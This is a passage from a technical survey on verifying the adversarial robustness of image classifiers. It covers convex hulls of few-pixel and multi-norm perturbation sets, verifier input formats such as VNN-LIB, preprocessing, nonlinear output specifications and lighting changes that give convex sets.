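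One half of the proof shows that the intersection contains the hull. An image with at most t changed pixels has at most t non-zero fractions, none above 1, so it lies in the intersection. Because the intersection is convex, it also contains the hull of all such images.

For the other half, consider the corners of the intersection, meaning the points that aren't the midpoint of any segment inside it. Suppose an image has a fraction strictly between 0 and 1:

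- If a second pixel also has such a fraction, one can raise either fraction slightly and lower the other by the same amount without leaving the set.
- If no other pixel does, the sum of the fractions is not a whole number. It is therefore below t, and the single fraction can move slightly in both directions.

In both cases the image is the midpoint of a segment in the set, so it isn't a corner. So at a corner every fraction is 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1, which means the adversary can submit that image. A compact convex set is the convex hull of its corners, which completes the proof.

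Minimising a linear function over the hull takes little work. The verifier computes how much each pixel can lower the function by moving to one end of its range, and subtracts the t largest of these drops. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work through an example with the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), a range of −1 to 1 for each pixel, and two changeable pixels. The function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 at the input. The first pixel can lower it by 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. The minimum depends on the set:

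- Box: 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12
- ℓ0 ball and its hull: 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6
- Polytope without the box: 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15

In the example, this function is the input to one unit of a small network, and the aim is to prove that the network's output is never negative. The proof succeeds only on the hull, where the lower bound on the output is 0.05. It fails on the box, where the bound is −1, and on the polytope.

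The polytope does so badly because it lets the adversary use the whole budget of 2 to move the third pixel to −2.65, far outside its range. Yet in high dimensions the polytope is hardly larger than the hull. With k pixels, the polytope's volume is tᵏ/k! times that of the box. For twenty pixels and t = 2, the polytope is only 0.002% larger than the hull by volume, while the box is about two trillion times as large as the hull.

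The excess consists of spikes that stick out of the box, one for each direction in which a pixel can move. For t = 2, a spike contains the images in which one fraction is above 1, which leaves less than 1 for all the others combined. It is a half-size copy of the part of the polytope where every pixel moves in the same direction as in the spike. In twenty dimensions, halving every length of a shape divides its volume by 2²⁰, about a million. But a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, however little volume surrounds that corner, so the tip of a spike can determine the bound. In tests on random subsets of up to 200 pixels, the polytope gave fewer proofs than even the box when t was above 4.

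### How much the hull proves

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the convex hull to GPUPoly, a verifier that runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors, and tried to prove robustness when the adversary may change any one pixel. They tested each network on the first 100 test images and used a complete verifier to count how many were actually robust. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and "PGD" in a network's name means it was trained on projected gradient attacks.

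| Data | Network | Correctly classified | Robust | Proved on the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

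On ConvBig, 94 images are robust, but linear bound propagation proves none of them robust. These failures can have two causes, which the table doesn't separate. The network may misclassify some point in the hull, as in the plus-sign example, in which case the loss comes from replacing the set with its hull. Or the network may be correct on the whole hull, but the straight lines that replace its ReLUs make the bound too low. The loss from these straight lines can be large even for a one-pixel attack, because the hull includes each pixel's full range. Many units then receive a wide range of inputs, over which a straight line fits a ReLU poorly.

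The hull is more useful as a part of a complete verifier. CoVerD, the strongest complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, doesn't check every set of t pixels separately. It works as follows:

1. It chooses larger sets of up to 200 pixels, so that every possible choice of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.
2. For each large set, it asks GPUPoly for a proof that covers every change to those pixels, with all other pixels fixed.
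3. If the proof fails, it breaks the set into smaller ones and tries again.

The original CoVerD lets all the pixels in a large set vary at once, as a box. With the convex hull, GPUPoly has to cover only the changes within the budget of t, so it can verify larger sets. CoVerD then has to call GPUPoly less often, which matters because one image can require a million calls. On the hardest benchmarks of robust images, using the hull made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

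CoVerD benefits more from convex hulls because it takes many smaller ones, each confined to a few of the pixels, instead of one hull of the whole ℓ0 ball. The union of these smaller hulls stays much closer to the set of inputs the adversary can produce.

### A certificate for the non-convex set itself

Incomplete methods can also benefit from the smaller set, provided they don't rely on linear functions. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, certify balls for values of p between 0 and 1. To measure a change, they raise the size of each pixel's change to the power p, add the results and raise the sum to the power 1/p. These balls have tips along the axes and dents in between. With p = 1/2 and a radius of 0.1, the ball around (0.5, 0.5) contains (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), but their midpoint is 0.2 from the center and so lies outside the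 ball. They describe the threat model as a softer version of the few-pixel attack, in which the adversary can also alter some extra pixels slightly without each one counting as a full pixel change.

Levine and Feizi's classifier divides each pixel's range into bins at random positions and gives a neural network only the bin each pixel is in, not its exact value. The score for each class is an average over many such divisions. If the bins have width Λ, the chance that a boundary separates two values a distance δ apart is δ/Λ, or 1 if δ is larger than Λ. The classifier also varies the width at random, with probabilities chosen so that the chance of separation becomes δᵖ/α, where α is a constant of at least 1. The network can respond to a change only if a boundary separates some pixel's old value from its new one. An attack therefore changes each average score, which lies between 0 and 1, by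 at most the sum of δᵖ over all pixels, divided by α. If half the gap between the two highest scores is larger than this, the prediction can't change.

The alternative is to use an existing certificate for ℓ1 balls, with an ℓ1 ball large enough to contain the fractional ball. That ℓ1 ball is convex, so it also contains the hull. On CIFAR-10 with p = 1/3 and a radius of 720, which amounts to just under nine colour values changed completely, the ℓ1 certificate covered 6.1% of the test images and the new method covered 20.8%. Each certificate needs its own network, so the two results differ in more than the shape of the set. The ℓ1 network classified 50.1% of the unaltered images correctly, and the new method's network classified 64.3% correctly.

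### The hull of two norm balls

If an adversary can choose between two norms, its perturbation set is the union of two balls. Around the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5), the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a square and the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.15 is a diamond. Neither contains the other, because the square's corners lie outside the diamond and the diamond's tips lie outside the square. Their union is an eight-pointed star, and its convex hull is an octagon.

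*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the convex hull of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball to derive guarantees for other ℓp norms without checking them separately. An affine classifier, which computes a linear function plus a constant, divides the space into two half-spaces. If it is correct on both balls, they lie in the same half-space. A half-space is convex, so it also contains their hull, and the classifier is correct on any ℓp ball that fits inside the hull, including an ℓ2 ball.

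The support function gives the radius of the largest such ball. Let ε₁ and ε∞ be the radii of the two given balls, both centred at the origin. The hull has the same support function as the union, which is the larger of the two balls' support functions. So an ℓp ball of radius r fits in the hull if, for all weights w,

r‖w‖_q ≤ max(ε₁ max|wᵢ|, ε∞(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and d is the number of pixels. Scale w so that the right side equals ε₁. Then no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the absolute values add up to at most ε₁/ε∞. Under these limits, ‖w‖_q is largest when as many weights as possible equal 1 and one more takes up the remainder. If α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, the number of ones is ε₁/ε∞ − α, and the largest possible radius is

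r = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

This agrees with Croce and Hein's theorem, which they prove by examining the faces of the hull. When p = 2 and ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the formula simplifies to √(ε₁ε∞).

The largest ℓp ball inside the union alone is smaller. The nearest image outside both balls changes one pixel by ε∞ and spreads the rest of ε₁ evenly over the other pixels. Its distance from the centre is

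(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

For 784 pixels, ε₁ = 28 and ε∞ = 1, the largest ℓ2 ball in the hull has radius √28, or about 5.29. The largest in the union has radius √(1 + 27²/783), or about 1.39. The hull therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius 3.8 times as large, close to the highest ratio possible in this dimension. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio can reach 5.3. The ratio grows because adding input values shrinks the ball in the union but not the one in the hull.

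### From affine classifiers to networks

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. It computes one affine function on each linear region, the set of images that share a pattern of active units. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so if it contains both balls, it also contains their hull, and the argument for affine classifiers applies. Croce and Hein's guarantee for networks uses the largest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls around the input that stay inside its linear region and on the correct side of the decision boundary.

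When the hull spans more than one region, the conclusion can be false. Suppose a network errs on the two-pixel image only when the first pixel is above 0.61 and the two pixels sum to more than 1.16. Such a network needs only one ReLU. It is correct on the square, where the first pixel never exceeds 0.6, and on the diamond, where the sum never exceeds 1.15. But it errs at (0.62, 0.55), which is in the octagon.

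Linear regions around training images are usually small, so Croce and Hein added a penalty to the training loss that pushes the boundaries of the regions and the decision boundary away from each image, in both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ distance. They then ran existing verifiers on the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls separately. This certifies the union without using its convex hull, but requires three proofs per image. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, they certified 79.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, they certified 35.4%, and their attacks showed that at most 36.2% were robust. Almost every network trained by other methods had a certified accuracy at or near zero on the union, including networks that resisted the attacks well. The new networks made more mistakes on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 47% of them, compared with 23% after ordinary training.

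*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses the hull as a rule of thumb for adversarial training. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. At these radii, the hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61, whereas their union contains one of radius only 0.22. If networks behave roughly like affine classifiers, training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks should therefore also protect against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5.

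To test this, Croce and Hein trained the same architecture with several pairs of radii. Every pair gave the same ℓ2 radius for the hull, about 0.62, but the radius for the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks were about equally robust to ℓ2 attacks, as expected from the hull's radius. This supports the rule for one architecture and one set of images, and the evidence comes from attacks rather than proofs.

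The rule also saves time. Running all three attacks on every batch and training on the worst took 466 seconds per pass through the data, whereas using either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ for each batch took 160 seconds. Both methods started from a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. After three passes, both had raised its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three kinds of attack, from 7.7% to 42.2%. With a much larger network, the faster method reached 51.2%.

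### Later results on several norms

Many networks are still trained and tested against a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and found that they were on average 23.5 percentage points less accurate under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

Union accuracy remains low on harder data. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. It reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, it reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5%. These accuracies were also measured using attacks and are not certified.

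In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) describe their certified training method as the first deterministic one for several norms that works with ordinary architectures. It computes a certified-training loss for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and trains on the larger loss. An extra term keeps the margin bounds for the two balls similar on images that the network already provably classifies correctly, so that improving robustness in one norm reduces it less in the other.

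On CIFAR-10, with radii of 1 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, certified training for ℓ∞ alone gave a certified union accuracy of 3.5%, and training for ℓ2 alone gave 0%. Jiang and colleagues reached 26.3% by training from scratch and 29.3% by briefly retraining an ℓ∞ network. However, the retrained network classified 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 49.5% for the one trained from scratch. On MNIST, with radii of 2, 1 and 0.3, training from scratch raised certified union accuracy from 38.5% to 70.5%.

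The best certified figure on CIFAR-10, 29.3%, is well below the 51.2% that Croce and Hein measured with attacks, even though their ℓ1 radius was twelve times as large. Part of this gap may come from comparing attacks with proofs, but the networks also differ. Croce and Hein used a very large network and extra training images, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a seven-layer network that is standard in certified training.

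## In what form do verifiers accept a convex set?

Most verifiers accept perturbation sets described as boxes, and many accept little else. Adding a suitable layer to the network eases this restriction by turning many other convex sets into boxes.

### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the specification from a file in VNN-LIB, a query language. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample by listing conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The verifier searches for an input that meets all of them, and if none exists, the specification holds. A query that checks a two-pixel classifier on the square of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5) requires both pixels to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the margin to be zero or less.

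Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tool developers implemented incompatible variants of it, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain. Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), does have one. A query can add, subtract and multiply inputs and outputs, compare the results, and join conditions with "and" and "or". That covers far more than boxes:

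- A polytope is a list of linear inequalities.
- An ℓ2 ball is one quadratic inequality, such as (a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.5)² ≤ 0.01 for the disc of radius 0.1.
- The plus sign, which isn't convex, is two boxes joined by "or".

Published accounts disagree about how much of this is new. Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 offered the same arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. The missing grammar may explain the disagreement, since each tool interpreted the format in its own way.

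A query can refer only to the network's inputs, its outputs and, since version 2.0, its hidden layers. It can't introduce other variables, such as a brightness factor, so some simple sets are very long to write. With n pixels, listing the faces of an ℓ1 ball takes 2ⁿ linear inequalities, one for each combination of signs. With an extra variable per pixel for the size of its change, 2n + 1 inequalities would be enough.

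### What the tools use

Benchmarks in the annual verification competition rarely use this freedom. The competition had 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30, and only two of these descriptions name an input set other than a box. One benchmark uses a ball in the space of a generative model's controls rather than in the space of images. The other uses rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V measures how far a controlled aircraft is from its resting state. Most of the other descriptions give a lower and an upper bound for each input, and a few don't specify the shape. Four of the seven benchmarks that still lack a description exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so more than two of the 30 may use a set other than a box.

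A tool that accepts only boxes can still handle a nonconvex set such as the ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ if the network also outputs V(x). The input then ranges over a box, and the query adds the two inequalities to its conditions on the output. The same method works for any set that a network can test for membership, although the verifier then has to bound the membership test as well.

Internally, the tools use more varied shapes. CORA and PyRAT pass zonotopes through the network layer by layer, while NNV and nnenum use star sets. A star set contains all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the inequalities only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. A linear layer changes c and the vectors v but not the inequalities. Any polytope can serve as the starting set. General star sets are slower than zonotopes because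 bounding a linear function on them requires solving a linear program, while on a zonotope it takes one sum of absolute values. Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving that did not compete in 2026, also accepts linear constraints on the inputs.

α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks in 2026, uses linear bound propagation. The last step of this method works on any set whose support function the tool can compute. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice such tools typically assume a box, and measures the effect of this assumption on problems from control engineering, where the sets often have slanted sides. In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a dock, and proving that it keeps to its speed limit requires showing that a certain function stays negative. The allowed positions form an octagon with the dock cut out, and the allowed velocities form another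 octagon. For one of the speed limits, the linear upper bound on the function reaches +23.1 at a corner of the surrounding box, outside the allowed set. On the allowed set, the bound never exceeds −0.82, which completes the proof.

Yarbrough and colleagues get the second number by cutting the set into four polytopes, maximising the bound on each with a small linear program and taking the largest result. This reduced the number of branches 47-fold on the hardest region they tested. The linear programs take little compute because the spacecraft has only four input values, whereas an image has thousands. Some of the looseness remains because the lines that replace the network's nonlinear parts still come from the box.

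### A linear layer in front of the network

Suppose the adversary controls the brightness of the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) by adding the same amount t, between −0.1 and 0.1, to both pixels. The perturbation set is the segment from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), and the smallest box around it is the whole square of radius 0.1. A tool that reads only boxes can still treat the segment exactly. One puts a linear layer in front of the network that computes

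(a, b) = (0.5, 0.5) + t(1, 1).

The combined network has a single input, t, and its perturbation set is an interval, which is a one-dimensional box.

The frog classifier's margin, 3a − b − 0.65, becomes 0.35 + 2t, and its smallest value is 0.15. On the square, the smallest margin was −0.05. So the classifier is robust to these brightness changes, and the front layer lets a verifier that accepts only boxes prove it.

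The front layer also helps inside the network. In the earlier two-unit network, the second ReLU receives a − b, which is zero for every t. The verifier no longer has to replace that ReLU with a sloping line, and its bound rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the exact minimum. This works only if the verifier tracks that both pixels depend on t. Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value, so it would treat the front layer's output as the whole square again. Merging the front layer with the network's first linear layer avoids this, because two linear layers in a row equal one. The two units then receive 1 + 2t and 0 directly.

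A segment has no area, so comparing its size with the square's isn't very informative. If the adversary may also change each pixel independently by up to 0.01, the front layer has three inputs and the perturbation set is a thin hexagon with an area of 0.0084. The smallest box around it has an area of 0.0484, nearly six times as large. With ten pixels, the box is about 257 million times as large as the true set. The frog classifier's smallest margin is 0.11 on the hexagon and −0.09 on the box.

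One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, uses the plain bounding box. A camera moves along one line or turns about one axis, so the change has a single parameter. The benchmark records each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement and lets all 5,376 values vary independently within those bounds. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A linear front layer could not describe the resulting images exactly, because pixels don't change linearly as the camera moves.

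Any zonotope works like the brightness example, with one input per control. A convex hull of k listed images needs k inputs, which are the blending weights. The front layer multiplies each image by its weight and adds the results. The weights lie in a simplex, so the tool must accept the constraint that they sum to one. Linear bound propagation handles this constraint easily because the largest value of a linear function on a simplex is its largest coefficient.

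A box-only tool can replace the last weight with one minus the sum of the others, but it must then let the remaining k − 1 weights vary freely between 0 and 1. For three images, this turns the triangle into a parallelogram of twice the area. For eleven images that span ten dimensions, the resulting set has 3.6 million times the volume of the hull.

A front layer can also push pixels out of their valid range. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users name the front layer's output as a hidden value and require it to stay between 0 and 1, which removes the invalid images. If the real software instead resets values above 1 to 1, the network can do the same with a ReLU, because min(z, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z). The set of images is then no longer convex, but the verifier's input is still a box. Other nonlinear front layers extend the method, and some verifiers use piecewise linear constraints for rotations.

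### Preprocessing

Software usually processes a picture before the network receives it. If the adversary acts before this step, the set that reaches the network is the processed version of S(x).

Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each value and divides by a fixed scale. A box stays a box, but its side lengths change. With a scale of 0.25, a radius of 8/255 becomes 32/255. If red, green and blue have different scales, their radii also differ, and an ℓ2 ball becomes an ellipsoid.

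Resizing by linear interpolation also preserves convexity, because each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones, but it doesn't preserve boxes. Stretching two pixels a and b to three gives (a, (a + b)/2, b), so the middle pixel can never be brighter than both its neighbours. If a and b each range from 0.4 to 0.6, the smallest box around the resized set contains (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which resizing can't produce. Adding the resizing to the network as a linear layer avoids this problem, because the box can then be specified on the original picture.

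Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible levels for each value, so the possible pictures form a grid of separate points, not a convex set. If the original picture is on the grid and the radius is 8/255, each value away from the ends of its range has 17 possible levels. The convex hull of these points is the box, so a proof on the box covers every rounded picture. With other radii, rounding can move a picture outside the box. For example, an adversary who can change a value of 100 by up to 1.6 levels can submit 101.6, which the software rounds to 102. Adding half a level to the radius covers all these cases.

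JPEG compression applies a cosine transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds it. The transform is linear, so it preserves convexity, but the rounding doesn't. To enclose the result, one can transform S(x) and add a box that lets each coefficient vary by half a step. This enclosure is convex because it is a sum of convex sets, and the decoder is linear apart from rounding and clipping at the end. With strong compression the steps are large, and the added box may be larger than the adversary's set.

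### Properties of the output

A specification also needs a property of the output, and most verifiers expect a linear one, such as "the frog score exceeds the truck score". Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extend this to conditions of the form F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input, y is the output and F may be nonlinear. They call a specification convex-relaxable if a program can efficiently compute a bounded convex set that contains every triple (x, y, F(x, y)) for the inputs and outputs in question. The verifier adds this set to its relaxation of the network and maximises F. If the maximum is negative, the property holds.

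One of their examples takes the meaning of labels into account. A model that confuses a hamster with a mouse makes a smaller mistake than one that confuses a hamster with a truck. Let dⱼ be the distance in meaning between the true label and label j, and let the network give label j the probability exp(yⱼ)/Σₖ exp(yₖ). The specification says that the average distance must not exceed a threshold τ. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, turns this into

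Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − τ) ≤ 0.

The exponential is a curve, so Qin and colleagues replace it with the region between the curve and the straight line joining its ends.

Suppose the labels are frog, toad and truck, with distances 0, 0.2 and 1 from the true label, frog, and the threshold is 0.3. If the verifier shows that the frog and toad scores lie between 2 and 3 and the truck score lies between −1 and 0, the sum is at most −0.4e² + 0.7, or about −2.26. The property therefore holds, even though these bounds allow the network to answer "toad".

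Their other examples need conditions that compare or combine several quantities. A network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum must never predict a gain in energy, which gives a quadratic condition on both the input and the output. A program that reads handwritten digits and adds them up must keep the expected error of the sum small, whichever digits it misreads. The perturbation set can still be a box in all of these examples.

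VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the energy condition directly because it allows multiplication, but it has no exponentials or trigonometric functions. Benchmark designers get around such gaps by moving the calculation into the network. In ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, extra layers compute the sines and cosines and how badly a predicted solution violates the laws of power flow, so the query only has to limit the violation. In LinearizeNN, the output must stay close to a linear function of the input, so an extra connection copies the input to the output for use in the query.

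### The largest set on which a network is robust

All the methods above check whether a network is robust on a given set. One can also look for the largest set around an input on which the network is robust. For balls of a given norm, this means searching for one number, the radius. If a network is robust at some radius, it is robust at every smaller one, so a verifier can repeatedly halve the range of possible radii.

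GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) computes the radius for ReLU networks directly. It starts in the linear region that contains the input and lists that region's faces with their distances from the input. It then repeatedly crosses the nearest remaining face and adds the new region's faces to the list. When the nearest item on the list is a piece of the decision boundary, its distance is the radius. In the two-unit network, the nearest boundary point to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.375), so the largest robust disc has a radius of 0.125. Large networks can have far too many regions for the search to finish, but if it stops early, the distance reached so far is still a valid certificate.

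A ball can't grow once it touches the boundary in one direction, even if there is room in the others. In the two-unit network, brightening either pixel never lowers the margin. The largest robust box therefore lets both pixels range from just above 0.375 to 1, and its area is 6.25 times that of the largest robust square centred on the input.

Finding such a box is much harder with many inputs, because every interval has two ends to choose. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen present a method for this, MaRVeL, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*. It picks a candidate box and uses an accurate but slow verifier to find the box's weakest points, the inputs with the smallest margin. The gradients at these points show which sides can move outwards. If a box contains an error, MaRVeL returns to the last robust box and limits how far the sides involved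 may expand.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used brute force to compute the optimal boxes for a two-dimensional dataset. The average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimum, compared with at most 26% for earlier methods. On image and malware data, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) fix the radius and look for inputs that can vary without changing the prediction. The remaining inputs explain the prediction, because it depends on them. The usual method frees one input at a time and calls a verifier. In an example with nine medical measurements and a radius of 0.6, the verifier proves that the first five can vary together, finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh. The usual method then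 holds the seventh fixed, as if the verifier had found a counterexample for it too. Their method marks it as undecided and lets it keep varying in later checks, which reveals counterexamples for the eighth and ninth. This gives useful explanations even on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, where the verifier often runs out of time.

The largest robust set reflects how a network classifies inputs, so it may include inputs whose label ought to change. In the two-unit network, the largest robust box contains the all-white image (1, 1). The proof shows that the network classifies this image as a frog, but not that the label is correct.

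## Which changes of lighting, colour and blur are exactly convex?

A linear layer placed in front of the network can represent some everyday changes to a photograph exactly. For these changes the perturbation set is convex, and a verifier can work on it directly, without first enclosing it in a larger set.

A change is exactly convex if the changed image can be written as c + p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ, where c and the v's are fixed images and the adversary chooses the parameters p₁, …, pₖ from a convex set. The possible images then form a convex set, because affine maps preserve convexity.

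The formula only has to be linear in the parameters. The original picture x is fixed, so it can go through any processing first. For example, fading a photograph towards a cartoon version q(x) gives x + t(q(x) − x), which is linear in t however complicated q is. Raising every pixel to the power t usually gives a curve as t varies, rather than a straight line.

A set can also fail this test and still be convex. For example, as t runs from 0 to 1, adding 0.1t² to every pixel produces the same set of images as adding 0.1t, and that set is a line segment.

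### Brightness, contrast, colour and fog

Changing the contrast and brightness of an image x replaces it with ax + b, which multiplies every pixel by a and then adds b. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this form and lets a and b each range over an interval. The possible images then fill a parallelogram, which is convex, however many pixels the image has.

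For the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.6), let a range from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1. The parallelogram has corners at (0.06, 0.38), (0.26, 0.58), (0.34, 0.82) and (0.14, 0.62). Its area is 0.032, and the smallest box around it is nearly four times as large.

Some software adds the brightness first and then multiplies, which gives a(x + b) = ax + ab. The product ab is not linear in a and b, but replacing it with a new parameter c gives ax + c, which is linear in a and c. With the same ranges, c lies between −0.1a and 0.1a, so the pairs (a, c) fill a trapezoid. The set of images is still convex, but the verifier needs two linear constraints on a and c as well as a range for each.

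*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) lets the adversary brighten only pixels that are already bright. Each pixel above 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to 1, and the other pixels stay fixed. The set of allowed images is a box, which is a kind of zonotope, so the verifier represents it exactly. In one example, a handwritten 8 has 84 pixels above 1 − 0.085. With 64-bit numbers, that allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images, and a single run of the verifier proved that a convolutional network labels all of them as 8.

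Many colour changes are linear too. White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by three separate factors. Saturation can be defined as a one-parameter fade between the picture and its grey version.

Fog of uniform thickness mixes the image x with a fixed colour c and gives (1 − t)x + tc. As t grows, the image moves along a straight line towards a blank image of colour c. If the fog's colour is also unknown, tc is a product of two unknowns, and the same substitution works. For a grey fog between 0.7 and 0.9 and t up to 0.5, the pairs (t, tc) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.45).

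Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If a fraction u of the light survives each metre, a fraction u² survives two metres. Suppose an image has two pixels, one showing a black object one metre away and the other a black object two metres away, and the fog is white. The image is then (1 − u, 1 − u²), which is (0, 0) without fog and (0.5, 0.75) when u = 0.5. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.375), but fog that makes the first pixel 0.25 makes the second 0.4375, so the set of foggy images isn't convex.

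### Why light itself gives convex sets

When two lamps light a scene, the image is the sum of the images each lamp would produce alone, and dimming a lamp by half halves its contribution. Here "image" means the amount of light that reaches each pixel, before the camera processes it.

Let u be the image of a scene under one arrangement of lights and v its image under another. The blend λu + (1 − λ)v is the image under both arrangements at once, with the brightness of the first scaled by λ and that of the second by 1 − λ. So the images of a fixed scene under all possible lights form a convex set. This set is also a cone, meaning it contains every non-negative multiple of its points. Peter Belhumeur and David Kriegman described this illumination cone in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object Under All Possible Illumination Conditions?* (1998). The scene and the camera must stay still, but the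 result holds for any shape and material, including glossy ones, and for scenes with shadows.

No useful classifier is robust on the whole cone, because the cone contains the black image that every scene gives in the dark. A threat model therefore has to limit the lights. Suppose one lamp contributes (0.4, 0.1) to a two-pixel image, another contributes (0.1, 0.3), and each can vary in strength by 20% in either direction. The possible images fill a parallelogram with an area of 0.0176, compared with 0.032 for the smallest box around it.

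Unlike dimming a lamp, moving it does not produce a convex set of images. A matte surface reflects light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the lamp. Suppose two pixels show surfaces at right angles, and the lamp swings from directly in front of one to directly in front of the other. The image is then (cos θ, sin θ), with θ going from 0 to 90 degrees. The midpoint of the end images is (0.5, 0.5), but a lamp halfway along gives about (0.71, 0.71). Two lamps at half strength, one at each end, would give (0.5, 0.5). The convex hull of the images under one moving lamp therefore consists of the images under several lamps along its path, with its strength divided among them.

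For matte objects under distant lights, the cone is close to nine-dimensional, as Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showed in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003). The brightness of a surface is the cosine above when the surface faces the lamp and zero when it faces away. This brightness is almost a quadratic polynomial in the direction the surface faces. Such a polynomial has one constant term, three linear terms and five independent quadratic terms. These nine terms account for 127/128, or 99.2%, of the function's average square over all directions. So every image is roughly a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, provided objects don't cast shadows on one another.

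Computing those patterns requires knowing which way the surface at each pixel faces, and an ordinary photograph doesn't record that. Lighting sets can instead come from rendered scenes or from models learned from photographs.

Light from different sources adds, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) projected a computed pattern onto a real metal stop sign, and a classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit of 30. In their model, the attacker chooses a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1 for each projector pixel. The projector distorts each value with its own response curve. The surface then mixes the three colours linearly, and the background light adds a constant.

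The possible colours at each pixel form a convex set even though the response curve isn't linear. The three values vary independently, so they fill a box, and applying an increasing continuous function to each value gives another box. The linear mixing then tilts and stretches this box, which keeps it convex.

### Smooth bias fields

A bias field is a smooth pattern that multiplies the picture's pixel values, so one side may become brighter and the other darker. The term comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where imperfect equipment causes this effect, but bias fields can also imitate uneven lighting in photographs.

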